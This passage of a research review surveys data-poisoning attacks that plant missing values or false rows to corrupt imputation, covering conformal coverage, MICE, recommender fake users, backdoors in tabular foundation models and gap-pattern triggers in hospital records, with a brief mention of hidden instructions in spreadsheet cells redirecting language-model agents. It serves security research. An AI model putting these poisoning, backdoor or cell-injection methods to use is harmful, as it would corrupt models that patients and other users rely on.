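SAVAGE can also attack estimates of a model's uncertainty. Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the common split version, the modeler trains on part of the data, measures the prediction errors on the rest, and makes the ranges wide enough to cover 95% of those errors. The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the rows used to measure the errors, and deliberately introduced missing values can break that resemblance.

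Zhu and colleagues tested split conformal prediction and CP-MDA-Nested, a version designed for missing values, on data from 442 diabetes patients. The attacks had a budget of 30% but used less than that.

| Method | Promised coverage | Coverage with clean data | Coverage after the attack | Missingness rate of the attacked column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 95% | 96.2% | 91.7% | 22.7% |
| CP-MDA-Nested | 95% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 19.6% |
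| Split | 80% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 23.7% |
| CP-MDA-Nested | 80% | 81.6% | 73.5% | 20.3% |

A fall from 95% to 89% means that the true value is outside the range for about one patient in nine, instead of one in 20. CP-MDA-Nested assumes that whether a value is missing does not depend on the label once other information is known, and the gaps that SAVAGE creates violate this assumption.

The comparison doesn't include a baseline with random gaps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the gaps carefully. Random gaps might have raised coverage, since predictions are usually worse for rows with guessed values, and larger measured errors lead to wider ranges. The exact figures are also uncertain because the dataset has only 442 patients. Even with clean data, coverage at the 80% level varied by about five points between runs.

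### Comparison with gradient-based poisoning

Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with two established poisoning attacks, Back-Gradient and Gradient Canceling, which use the model's gradients to work out how to alter training data. SAVAGE can flip labels and remove rows as well as hide values, but in this comparison they allowed it only to hide values, so its results reflect the effect of missing values alone.

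The task was to predict income from census data using logistic regression, after BoostClean, an automated tool, had repaired the table. The random baseline is the most harmful of 100 random attempts.

| Attack | AUC with 10% of rows corrupted | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Back-Gradient | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gradient Canceling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE, missing values only | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

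SAVAGE did far more damage than the other attacks at 10%, but the difference was small at 50%. Random corruption had almost no effect at any level.

If a pipeline's only response to missing values is to fill them in, the best possible attack that alters features is at least as damaging as the best attack that hides the same entries. An attacker who can alter features could enter the filled values directly, and the modeler would train on the same table. Hiding values is therefore not inherently more harmful than falsifying them.

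The two gradient attacks did worse because of how they search. Zhu and colleagues explain that such attacks usually choose rows at random and overlook subgroups, such as people of a certain age and occupation. Most also ignore data cleaning, whereas SAVAGE reruns the whole pipeline after each attempt and sees what still works. A feature-altering attack with the same advantages might have matched or beaten it. (In a separate comparison with an attack on subgroups, SAVAGE flipped labels, so that result has no bearing on gaps.)

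SAVAGE's results with other kinds of error also suggest that hiding values is a weaker attack than flipping labels or removing rows when the search method is the same. On the employee data, flipping labels in 25% of the rows pushed the AUC below 0.45 for every cleaning tool tested. Achieving this with missing values required changing about 50% of the rows. Selection bias, which removes whole rows, did similar damage to label flipping at the same 25%. A supplier who can leave out entire records unnoticed may therefore have little reason to hide individual values.

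## How much does the choice of imputation method matter?

When a supplier hides values, the modeler still chooses how to fill them in. In the published tests, mean imputation was the easiest method to attack. Methods that predict a missing value from the rest of its row usually did better, but none resisted every attack.

### How a simple fill spreads an omission

The hospital table had no missing values until the supplier created some, but most real tables already have them. Simple imputation fills every gap in a column with the same number, so a supplier who shifts that number also changes the filled-in values in rows that nobody tampered with.

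Suppose a column has 1,000 rows, of which 200 have ordinary gaps and 800 have observed values averaging 50. Mean imputation fills the 200 gaps with 50. If the supplier hides 40 observed values (4% of the column) that average 150, the remaining 760 average 44.7. Mean imputation then fills all 240 gaps with 44.7, which changes 24% of the column.

Most of the error is still in the 40 chosen rows, where the fill is about 105 too low. In the other 200 rows, the fill drops by only 5.3. But a small shift can matter if the model uses thresholds. A decision tree that splits at 45 would now send all 200 rows down the other branch.

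The median is harder to move by hiding extreme values. Hiding the 40 highest of 800 values moves the median only 20 places down the sorted list. In a column with two possible values, however, hiding a few values can flip the median from one to the other. Suppose a column has 351 ones, 349 zeros and 300 gaps. The median is 1, so the modeler fills every gap with 1. If the supplier hides three of the ones, zeros outnumber ones 349 to 348 and every fill becomes 0. The share of ones in the filled column falls from 65.1% to 34.8%. Filling with the most frequent category has the same weakness. Hiding a few values is enough only when the counts are nearly tied. With 400 ones and 300 zeros, the supplier would have to hide 101 ones.

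Changing many entries doesn't necessarily change the model. Suppose ones mark patients who took a drug and zeros mark those who didn't, and 60% of the first group recovered, compared with 40% of the second. If the 300 gaps are a random sample of patients, the slope is about 0.15 whether the modeler fills them with ones or zeros. But suppose the patients with gaps were sicker, and only 20% of them recovered. Filling their gaps with ones makes the drug look almost useless, with a slope of 0.02, while filling them with zeros gives a slope of 0.29. Three hidden values are then enough to turn one result into the other. The supplier didn't need to create the link between gaps and recovery, because it already existed in the ordinary gaps.

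### Attacks designed for one method and used on another

One measure of a method's resistance is how many values an attacker must hide. In the p-value experiments in their 2024 preprint, Koyuncu and colleagues hid less than half as many values to attack mean imputation as to attack complete-case analysis, on every dataset where they tried both.

BLAMM's optimization produced these amounts, which aren't proven minimums. Its penalty for each hidden value was the same for both methods on the wine and credit data. On the house-price data, the penalty was five times higher for the attack on complete-case analysis, but that attack still hid more than twice as many values as the other.

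Mean imputation can move a model's coefficients toward the attacker's target even when the missing values are chosen at random. The preprint measures the distance between the modeler's coefficients and the target as a fraction of the total size of the target coefficients. For house prices, this distance is 1.16 without an attack. Hiding 18.1% of the incomes at random and filling them with the mean reduces it by about a third, to 0.76. Dropping randomly chosen rows leaves it at 1.16.

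An attacker may not know which method the modeler will use, so the same researchers also tested each set of gaps against the other methods. The table gives the targeted feature's average p-value for house prices, wine quality and credit risk, in that order. A value above 0.05 means the attack succeeded, and "~0" means less than 0.0001.

| How the modeler handles gaps | Gaps designed for mean imputation | Gaps designed for dropping rows | Gaps designed for regression imputation |
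|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.09 / 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Dropping rows | ~0 / ~0 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.60 / 0.82 |
| Regression imputation | ~0 / ~0 / 0.42 | 0.0004 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.81 |
| MICE | ~0 / ~0 / 0.41 | ~0 / 0.003 / 0.70 | ~0 / 0.001 / 0.66 |

Gaps designed to exploit row dropping also worked against mean imputation on all three datasets, but gaps designed to exploit mean imputation worked against row dropping only on the credit data. An attacker who has to guess the modeler's method would therefore do better to assume row dropping.

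Part of this difference probably comes from the number of hidden values. The attacks on complete-case analysis hid more than twice as many, which helps them against any method. The preprint doesn't compare the two designs at equal missingness rates, so its results don't separate the effect of hiding more values from the effect of choosing them differently.

Attacks designed for models that drop incomplete rows also carried over well to regression imputation, as one would expect, since a regression imputer learns from the rows where the value is present. The exception is house prices, where income remained significant (p = 0.0004), but even there the distance to the attacker's target was only 0.16. With about 16,500 training rows, a coefficient can be close to zero and still be significant.

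### How well did MICE resist?

By the p-value criterion, MICE was the most robust strategy in these tests, as Koyuncu and colleagues say. But it failed on the two small datasets, credit (1,000 rows) and diabetes (442 rows). On the diabetes data, gaps designed to exploit row deletion raised the average p-value for sex to 0.61, compared with 0.003 for random gaps. Before the attack, the targeted feature's p-value was around 0.0005 in both small datasets, while the evidence for it in the two larger ones was overwhelming. MICE's successes may therefore owe as much to the size of the larger datasets as to the method.

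The coefficients tell a less comforting story. For house prices, the distances to the attacker's target were:

| How the modeler handles gaps | Gaps designed for mean imputation | Gaps designed for dropping rows | Gaps designed for regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Dropping rows | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Regression imputation | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
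| MICE | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Without an attack, the distance to the target is 1.16, so the gaps designed for dropping rows moved the MICE model more than three-quarters of the way there. Income stayed highly significant, so a modeler who checked only that would see nothing wrong. But the model's predictions got worse, with the unexplained share of the variation in house prices rising from 42% with complete data to 50% under MICE with these gaps, about halfway to the 59% of the attacker's target model.

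MICE also did worse than dropping rows against gaps designed for mean imputation (0.69 compared with 1.12). This may be because MICE keeps each affected row's real house price and pairs it with an imputed income, whereas dropping the row removes both. The wine data show the same pattern, but the distance there mostly reflects the coefficient for density, which is far larger than the others.

BLAMM does not simulate MICE, so these tests attacked MICE only with gaps designed for other ways of handling missing data. On the house-price data, regression imputation kept income significant when the gaps were designed for dropping rows, but not when they were designed for regression imputation (p = 0.56). MICE might also fail against a tailored attack. The test also used little of what MICE can do, because MICE is built to impute several columns in turn and only one column had gaps.

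### Ranking imputers by the worst pattern found

SAVAGE runs the modeler's own pipeline, so it avoids the problem of borrowed attacks. Zhu and colleagues compared four imputers on Adult, a table of US census records often used to predict whether someone has a high income. Up to half of the training rows had missing values.

The table gives the resulting AUC for each imputer. Guessing would score 0.5.

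| Imputer | AUC under the worst rule found |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.39 |
| Iterative (predicts each column from the others in turn, like MICE) | 0.53 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.67 |

With median imputation, the model ranks a high earner above a low earner only 36% of the time (an AUC of 0.36), which is worse than chance. With the iterative imputer, it is barely better than chance. Nearest-neighbour imputation did best, with an AUC of 0.67, but that is still poor compared with the 0.85 that a model kept under random corruption on a census-income task with a different cleaning tool.

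The gap between the two simple fills and the other two imputers is large enough to take seriously, but SAVAGE's scores are too noisy to draw conclusions from the difference between the median and the mean. A pattern that SAVAGE's rules can't express might hurt nearest-neighbour imputation more.

Nearest-neighbour imputation may have an advantage because it fills in missing values from similar records. If the attacker hides working hours for managers in their forties, the imputer can estimate them from managers in their thirties, while a linear imputer has to fit one relationship to all the remaining records. The advantage would disappear if the attacker also hid the hours of all the similar people.

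The model trained on the imputed data matters too. Forests of decision trees held up best, both against SAVAGE and in the Twins experiment with full control. One possible reason is that trees can isolate the rows that received a simple fill. If 240 rows all contain exactly 44.7, a tree can separate them from the rest with one split just below that value and one just above it, whereas a linear model has a single coefficient for the whole column. But the gaps in the Twins data were designed with BLAMM against a logistic regression, so the causal forest may have done well partly because the attack targeted a different model.

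### What the other columns can recover

Another column helps to the extent that it predicts the hidden value. Suppose the hospital's table also includes a pharmacy record, z, which matches the true x for 90% of patients, with errors unrelated to recovery. The modeler uses z only to fill gaps in x. In the balanced attack, regression imputation without z gave a slope of 0. With z, the imputer fills gaps in x with 0.9 when z is 1 and 0.1 when z is 0, and the slope rises to 0.14, closer to the true 0.2.

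The share of the slope that the modeler recovers is roughly the square of the correlation between x and z, so a moderately informative column helps less than one might expect. A perfect match between z and x would give a slope of 0.2. If z matched x for only 60% of patients, the correlation would be 0.2 and its square 0.04, so the slope would be about 0.01.

The attacker can also respond by hiding more values. If the hospital hides x for 20 patients in each of the two larger groups instead of ten, the slope falls to about −0.01 even with the 90% pharmacy record. In the remaining rows, patients who recovered were less likely to have taken the drug, and the imputer applies that false pattern to the gaps. The extra column doubles the number of gaps the attack needs, from 20 to 40, but doesn't prevent it. A supplier who controls z could also hide it in the same rows, which would leave the imputer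 with nothing useful.

In *Missing Data in Confounders*, Huang and Liu reach a similar conclusion for treatment effects without assuming an attacker. A confounder is a variable that affects both whether someone gets the treatment and their outcome. When confounders are MNAR, they show that imputation gives an unbiased treatment effect only if the modeler can impute the missing values perfectly. This requirement is strange because a column that the other columns predict perfectly adds no information, so the modeler could have left it out.

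Using the other columns can make things worse. The workshop notes *Missing Data Handling for Policy Research & RCTs* list two special cases in which dropping incomplete rows outperforms both multiple imputation and FIML. In one, a feature's gaps depend on its own value but not on the outcome, so the complete rows still give the right slope. If people with high incomes hide them, for example, an imputer has to learn to predict income from the outcome and the other columns using rows with too few high incomes. No method is safest against every pattern of missing data, and an attacker who knows which method is used can choose a pattern that it handles badly.

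### Treating a gap as information

Some methods don't estimate the missing value. In *Doubly robust treatment effect estimation with missing attributes* (2019), Mayer, Sverdrup and colleagues add a rule called "missing incorporated in attributes" (MIA) to the causal forest. At each split, a tree can send the rows with a missing value to either side, or separate them from all the rows without one, so it doesn't need the values to be missing at random (MAR).

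Koyuncu and colleagues report that, on the Twins data, gaps designed for mean imputation still inflated the estimate when the modeler used MICE or a causal forest with MIA. The published paper describes this result only in words and puts the figures in an appendix. Any estimate above the true effect counts as "inflated", so the description doesn't show that these methods did as badly as mean imputation.

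A tree can give a wrong estimate even when its inputs show exactly which values are missing. In the earlier example, the attacker hides gestational age for heavier twins born very early and lighter twins born relatively late. If this affects 7% of the babies, the tree puts those babies in one group. Perhaps 60% of the heavier twins in that group died and 10% of the lighter ones, so the heavier twins appear to face a risk 50 percentage points higher. Averaged over all the babies, this adds 3.5 points, which is enough to change the overall estimate from −1.6 to about +2. The method assumes that among babies with the same recorded values and the same gaps, the treatment is unrelated to other causes of death, and the attacker chose the gaps to make that assumption false.

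Imputation can bias a treatment effect even without an attacker. *To Impute or not to Impute? Missing Data in Treatment Effect Estimation* (2022) reports that this bias may be very small and can shrink as more values go missing, because the patterns behind it become less visible. A fair test of an attack on MICE therefore has to compare missing values chosen by the attacker with randomly chosen ones, as Koyuncu and colleagues do.

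An indicator column gives a linear model similar information, but it doesn't help in the hospital table. With a single feature, a constant fill and an indicator, least squares gives exactly the same slope as dropping the incomplete rows, which is 0 after the balanced attack.

The indicator can also cause harm. In the 17-gap version of the attack, every patient with a hidden x recovered, so a model with an indicator would learn that a missing treatment record means certain recovery. It would predict a 100% chance of recovery for any new patient whose treatment record was missing, compared with about 50% without the indicator. The supplier may not have intended this, but someone could plant such a link on purpose. Koyuncu and colleagues did not test indicator columns in their p-value experiments or their Twins experiment.

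### Does pooling several imputations help?

MICE normally produces several filled-in tables, but Koyuncu and colleagues used only one for each mask. They say in the 2024 preprint that pooling several tables could make the attacks less effective. They didn't test this, but the pooling formulas suggest when it would be true.

With m filled copies, the pooled coefficient is the average of the m coefficients, and its variance is

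T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance that the software reports for a single copy, and B is the variance of the coefficient between copies. Averaging removes the luck of a single draw, but not the bias that every copy inherits from the attacker's choice of rows.

In the attack that exaggerated the drug's benefit, the slope was 0.50 after dropping rows and 0.59 after regression imputation. Pooling random fills would give a slope of about 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.10, almost the same as dropping the rows. Pooling would therefore avoid the extra damage from regression imputation, but the slope would still be two and a half times the true value.

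Pooling could help an attacker who wants a feature to look irrelevant, because adding B makes the standard error larger, which raises the p-value for any given coefficient. On the wine data, MICE kept alcohol significant with an average p-value of 0.003. The standard error would have to grow by roughly half to raise that to 0.05, which is unlikely with 15% of one column missing. The preprint's remark is most convincing for attacks meant to create a significant effect, but the attacks in its MICE experiments were meant to remove one.

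### Widely used methods without a direct test

SAVAGE covers nearest-neighbour imputation, one of the methods that BLAMM can't yet target, but only for lowering a model's performance. It is still unknown whether a supplier could use nearest-neighbour imputation to manipulate one coefficient while leaving the rest of the model intact.

Generative imputers, which use neural networks to draw plausible values, are newer but not necessarily safer. Koyuncu and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that older methods, including MICE, can fill ordinary gaps better. Some generative imputers do model why values are missing, which could help against planted gaps if the model's assumptions were right.

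The direct literature also contains no attack designed for random-forest imputers, which do well on ordinary gaps. The Sentinel Initiative (2025), a US Food and Drug Administration program that monitors the safety of medical products, describes earlier work comparing complete-case analysis, indicators, a single random-forest imputation and several forms of MICE, among other methods. The tests hid 10% to 50% of the data under MCAR, MAR and MNAR mechanisms. MICE with its default settings and MICE with random forests did best overall. However, these tests did not use gaps chosen to cause harm. On the house-price data, random gaps barely affected default MICE, but it lost most of its coefficient accuracy when the gaps were planted.

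## Can an attacker corrupt the filling instead of the gaps?

An imputer fills gaps using the values that are present, so an attacker who can falsify those values can change the fills without creating any gaps. This requires the ability to alter entries, add rows or tamper with the imputer, which is different from the access needed to hide values. Signed records would expose altered entries. The attack can also change the values filled into rows that other people supplied.

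### False values that feed the imputer

Suppose a column has 700 observed values and 300 ordinary gaps, and the modeler uses mean imputation. If an attacker raises seven of the observed values by 200 each, the total rises by 1,400, so the mean and each of the 300 filled values rise by 2. Editing seven rows therefore changes 307, and the other 300 may all come from honest suppliers. Those suppliers could check their own records and find nothing wrong, because the error appears only after the modeler merges the data and fills the gaps.

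Mean-filled rows have no effect on the slope of a single-feature model, so the 300 shifted fills matter only when the table has other features or the model uses thresholds. A range check might catch values that are 200 too high, but raising 70 values by 20 each shifts the fill by the same amount.

An attacker can target one particular gap if the table is filled by nearest-neighbour imputation. *Imputation procedures in surveys using nonparametric and machine learning methods* (2020) describes the single-neighbour version as donor imputation, because the gap receives the actual answer of the most similar respondent in the file. An attacker who knows a person's other answers can plant a row that matches them and has a false value in the incomplete column, and this row becomes the donor. With five neighbours, one planted row has less influence. If four genuine neighbours earn $40,000 and the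 planted row lists $140,000, the gap is filled with the average, $60,000. Five planted rows would bring it to $140,000. The paper also notes that close matches become hard to find in tables with many columns. Few genuine rows in such a table would match as closely as a planted copy.

The available evidence on donors is about accidental errors. *Data Imputation through the Identification of Local Anomalies* (2014) reports that nearest-neighbour imputation is sensitive to random corruption of the training data, applied with a probability of 0.05, because the donor's own value may be corrupt. *A Comparison of Full Information Maximum Likelihood and Machine Learning Missing Data* (2023) warns that with few neighbours, minor changes among them make the filled-in values unstable. An attacker who chooses the donor should do more damage than random errors, but neither paper tests this.

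In regression imputation, rows with extreme predictor values, called high-leverage points, can influence the fills much more than other rows. Suppose the imputer predicts men's weight from their height using 700 complete rows, and the heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm. The attacker adds seven rows, each with a weight 50 kg above what the height would predict. If these men are of average height, every fill rises by about 0.5 kg. If they are 20 cm taller than average, the fitted line tilts, so the fill rises by about 3 kg for a man 14 cm above average height and falls by about 2 kg for a man 14 cm below it.

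MICE could spread a false value further, because it also uses each column it imputes to help predict the others. *Multiple Imputation Methods under Extreme Values* (2026) studies multiple imputation on simulated 500-row tables contaminated with high-leverage points. But no attacker chose these points, so the study can't show how far one could move the imputed values.

All of these attacks are ordinary feature poisoning or row insertion, and imputation spreads their effects to the filled-in values. No published experiment seems to separate the damage done through those values from the damage the false rows would do anyway.

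### When the filled table is the product

In a recommender system, the filled-in values can be the final output. The MovieLens dataset, for example, has 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, so about 99.5% of the possible ratings are missing. Matrix completion predicts them by assuming that people's tastes depend on a few factors. It gives each user i a short list of numbers, u_i, and each film j another, v_j, and predicts the rating as their dot product, u_i · v_j. A common algorithm, alternating minimization, fits the users' numbers while holding the films' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

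Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked out how to poison this process. Their attacker knows the algorithm and its settings and can add a limited number of fake users, each of whom rates a limited number of films. The fake users can't change anyone else's ratings, but they help to determine the films' numbers, which satisfy

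λ v_j = Σ (rating_ij − u_i · v_j) u_i

where the sum runs over all users who rated film j, real or fake, and λ is a small constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large.

In a simplified case with only one factor, u_i = 1 for every user and λ close to zero, v_j is the film's average rating and matrix completion becomes mean imputation. Li and colleagues shifted the ratings to a scale from −2 to 2. If a film has ten ratings that average 0.8 on that scale, two fake ratings of 2 raise the prediction to 1.0 for everyone who hasn't rated the film. If the film had 1,000 ratings with the same average, the two fakes would raise it by only about 0.002.

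The attacker may want to make all the predictions worse, promote or demote a chosen film, or promote it while changing the other predictions as little as possible. Li and colleagues search for the best fake ratings with a two-level method like BLAMM's. They fit the recommender, calculate how a small change in each fake rating would affect its predictions, adjust the fake ratings and repeat.

On MovieLens, the optimized fake users did more damage than fake users with random ratings. But they rated randomly chosen films, so a statistical test could tell them from real users. A second version of the attack made the fake users resemble real ones. It did slightly less damage, and the same test could not tell the fake users from real ones (the p-value was about 0.7). This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because Li and colleagues used that test to decide how closely the fake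 users should resemble real ones. They suggest that a defender could look for unusual correlations between ratings instead.

Later work extended these attacks to other kinds of recommender. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) optimizes fake accounts against systems that rely on similar users or items. This is the closest published counterpart to planting donors for nearest-neighbour imputation. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) attacks matrix-factorization systems that output a short list of recommendations. The attack first identifies the most influential real users for a given target item.

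Newer work also relies less on Li and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) designs fake users to work against recommenders other than the one the attacker practised on. It tests adding fake users equal to 1% to 9% of the number of real users, and adding more generally does more damage. Giving each fake user more items strengthens the attack only up to a point, possibly because the extra items add noise.

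Some newer recommenders predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks them by inserting fake histories in which a trigger item comes just before the item the attacker wants to promote. The attack then affects users whose own history ends with the trigger item.

Researchers in a separate field, robust matrix completion, study how well an algorithm can recover a table when some observed entries are wrong. *RGNMR* (2025) gives theoretical guarantees for one such algorithm and includes simulations with 5% of entries corrupted. One step of its proof assumes that the share of corrupted entries is known, but a modeler facing an attacker would have to guess it.

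Attacks that add fake users fit the existing category of row insertion, unlike Cheng and Ge's attack, which reveals only true entries. Row insertion is unusually effective against matrix completion because so much of the table is empty, so a film's few ratings can determine what the system predicts for more than 100,000 people.

### Imputers that someone else supplies

A modeler can also use an imputer that someone else has trained. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduces TabImpute, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables with different patterns of gaps. The paper evaluates it on 11 patterns, nine of them MNAR. Whoever distributes such a model could train it to fill certain gaps wrongly. Unlike feature poisoning, this attack wouldn't require access to the modeler's table, which would contain no trace of it. No published study seems to have tested backdoors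 or any other kind of poisoning in a pretrained imputer.

The closest experiments are on tabular foundation models. These pretrained networks read a set of labelled rows, called the context, and predict the label of a new row without further training. Such a model can also impute missing values if the modeler treats the incomplete column as the label and the rows where that column is observed as the context.

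Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an attack that amounts to planting a donor. He copied the row whose label the attacker wanted to change, gave the copy the wrong label and put it in a context of at most 2,400 rows. Across 30 datasets, one copy reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them, while predictions for other rows hardly changed. Copies with the correct label had almost no effect, so the false label caused the reversals.

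Models trained in the usual way were not generally safer. The same copies almost always fooled a random forest but rarely fooled logistic regression. If the result carries over to imputation, an attacker who knows the rest of a row could choose the value that fills its gap. Alparslan points out that a check for duplicates would easily find the exact copies.

Less targeted attacks do less damage. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the most harmful of three context-poisoning attacks lowered TabPFN's average score on 49 datasets from 0.854 to 0.828. XGBoost's score fell further, from 0.828 to 0.782. These averages can look reassuring even when an attacker fully controls a few chosen rows.

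Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used network traffic data to compare false rows with a biased choice of true ones. Ten false rows in a context of 2,000 planted a backdoor that made TabPFN-2.5 accept 96% of malicious traffic containing the trigger as harmless, and TabICL more than 99%. In another test, they changed no values or labels but filled up to 20% of the context with genuine rows that resembled the opposite class. This caused no consistent loss of accuracy.

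That experiment used a simple attack, so selecting true data may still be harmful in other cases. The attack picked rows by a fixed measure of similarity and took equal numbers from each class, whereas SAVAGE and BLAMM search for the choice that does the most damage. The models also classified almost all the ordinary traffic correctly, so there was little confusion to exploit. Nassiri and colleagues dropped rows with missing values, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about filling gaps.

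Institutions that can't pool their records may train an imputer together through federated learning. In a simple version, each hospital trains on its own data and sends the model's parameters to a server, which averages them. *Fed-MIWAE* (2023) notes that institutions usually handle missing data separately, and proposes a shared imputer that is about as accurate as the best centralized method.

A malicious participant in this arrangement can send false parameters without falsifying any records. Suppose four hospitals contribute equally to one coefficient, and three of them send 1. The fourth can make the average −0.5 by sending −5. A server could reject such an extreme value, but smaller changes would be harder to distinguish from real differences between hospitals.

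The danger may be greatest when some participants don't measure a feature at all. *Fed-ReMasker* (2026) studies this situation and makes sure that at least one participant observes each feature. If only one hospital measured a particular blood value, every other hospital's fills for it would depend on what the shared model learned from that hospital's data, and the other hospitals would have no measurements of their own to compare with the fills.

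Researchers have studied malicious participants in federated classifiers. *XFED* (2026), for example, presents an attack in which malicious participants, without coordinating, target systems designed to tolerate them. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on federated imputers. Fan mentions only a few studies of federated imputation and discusses them in terms of privacy. The one recent attack aimed specifically at imputation models, in *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026), also concerns privacy. It queries a model to learn about hidden values and does not corrupt the fills.

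Language models can also fill in missing cells. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) compared five of them with six other imputers on 29 datasets. The language models were more accurate, but this advantage seemed to depend on their pretraining data. *Data Language Models* (2026) also found lower errors for language models than for classical methods and TabPFN. It mainly promotes a rival model, but it plausibly attributes the lower errors to language models' general knowledge of which values are likely in a named field.

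Hiding or falsifying values in the table might be less effective against a language model that relies on general knowledge, although neither paper tested this. But such a model can mistake text in a cell for an instruction. *StruPhantom* (2025) showed that hidden instructions in files such as spreadsheets can redirect language-model agents, and *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes how planted cell contents can corrupt an agent's reasoning or end up in the code it runs. Neither of these two papers is about imputation. An instruction that changed the fills would be a new route of attack, because it would work through the meaning of the text rather than through statistical influence on the imputer.

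### Gaps as a backdoor trigger

The attacks so far change the filled values, but an attacker can also use the positions of the gaps as a signal. Two studies of hospital records show the difference. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted a trigger in the recorded values of a dataset with about 57% of entries missing. They left every gap unchanged because an unrealistic pattern of gaps could reveal the attack.

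Imputation can strengthen a trigger of this kind. Hospital pipelines often fill each gap with the patient's most recent measurement. If a nurse records blood pressure at hours 3 and 9, a false value at hour 3 also fills hours 4 to 8, so one altered entry becomes six. With 57% of entries missing, there are about 1.3 gaps for every measurement. But the trigger is still ordinary feature poisoning and would also exist in a table without gaps.

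In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the gaps themselves as the trigger. They trained models to predict deaths using 17 measurements per hour from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The models received the filled-in table and its mask, which had 48 × 17 = 816 entries.

The attacker chooses a trigger mask, which is a pattern of gaps, then edits some training records to match it by deleting measurements where the mask has a gap and filling cells where it has none. The attacker also reverses these patients' recorded outcomes, so the model learns to associate the pattern with the wrong answer. Giving a new patient's record the same pattern activates the backdoor. A random pattern might look suspicious, so Joe and colleagues trained a small generative network to produce realistic ones.

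When 0.4% of the training records were poisoned, the linear model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98% of triggered records. The 2021 attack had to poison 3% to reach the same success rate. Joe and colleagues explain that the older trigger could appear only where a value had been measured, so it varied from record to record, whereas the mask was always the same. When 2% of the records were poisoned, the trigger reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model identifies the patients who die, by up to 0.45. The poisoned models did worse on triggered records than random guessing. On ordinary records, the area fell by only about 0.01 on average.

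The attack was easier to notice when its aim was to hide deaths. Only 13.5% of the patients in the training data died, so poisoning 5% of all records meant relabeling more than a third of the deaths, and the model's performance on ordinary patients fell too. The evidence that the masks look realistic is also limited. Generated masks resembled real ones about as much as real ones resembled each other, but each run seems to use a single trigger mask, and Joe and colleagues didn't test whether someone would notice many patients with exactly the same 816-entry pattern.

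This trigger is new compared with feature poisoning, because the fills do hardly any of the work. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult against models that don't learn from masks. Its reach therefore depends on how much of the gap pattern survives preprocessing:

| What the pipeline does with gaps | Can the model tell where they were? |
|---|---|
| Adds a mask or indicator columns | Yes |
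| Passes them to a model that accepts missing values | Yes |
| Fills them with a constant | Often, if the model can single out that value |
| Repeats the last measurement | Partly, because identical values in a row suggest gaps |
| Fills them with predictions plus random noise | Much less, because the fills resemble real values |
| Drops incomplete rows | No, because rows with the trigger never reach training |

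XGBoost and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a pretrained model, both accept missing values directly, which Kumo Tabular receives as a special code. Its developers add artificial gaps to between a fifth and just over a quarter of its synthetic training tables, which should help it learn from ordinary gaps. The same ability could let it respond to a planted pattern of gaps, but the backdoor tests by Nassiri and colleagues used altered values rather than missing ones.

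Joe and colleagues' attacker falsifies outcomes, but a supplier might be able to plant a similar backdoor just by hiding true values. The 17-gap attack on the hospital table already creates one in a model with an indicator column, because anyone who later left out a new patient's treatment could make that patient look certain to recover. Ordinary gaps would weaken the backdoor. If 20 patients had planted gaps and all recovered, but another 20 had ordinary gaps and only half recovered, the model would predict a 75% chance of recovery instead of 100%. A supplier could avoid this by hiding a combination of columns that rarely go missing together. Nobody appears to have tested such a backdoor.

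## Can planted gaps be told from ordinary ones?

A modeler can't always tell planted gaps from ordinary ones using the table alone, because an attack and ordinary data loss can produce identical tables. Checks on the table can catch careless attacks, but the modeler needs outside information to find out whether the missing values differ from what the observed ones suggest.

### Two hospitals with the same table

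After the balanced attack, the modeler has 20 complete rows in each of the four groups and 20 rows without x, half of them for patients who recovered. A second hospital, where the drug has no effect, could produce an identical table. If it has 25 patients in each group and a computer fault erases x for five in each, the modeler again receives 20 complete rows per group, plus ten recovered and ten unrecovered patients without x. The true slope is 0.2 in the first hospital and 0 in the second.

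The match doesn't depend on exact counts. Suppose the first hospital hides each x in its two larger groups with probability 1/3, and the fault in the second erases each x with probability 1/5. The expected shares are then the same for every kind of row:

| Row in the delivered table | First hospital (planted gaps) | Second hospital (random gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug, recovered | 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.20 |
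| Took the drug, did not recover | 0.20 | 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.20 |
| No drug, recovered | 0.20 | 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.20 |
| No drug, did not recover | 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.20 |
| x missing, recovered | 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10 | 0.50 × 1/5 = 0.10 |
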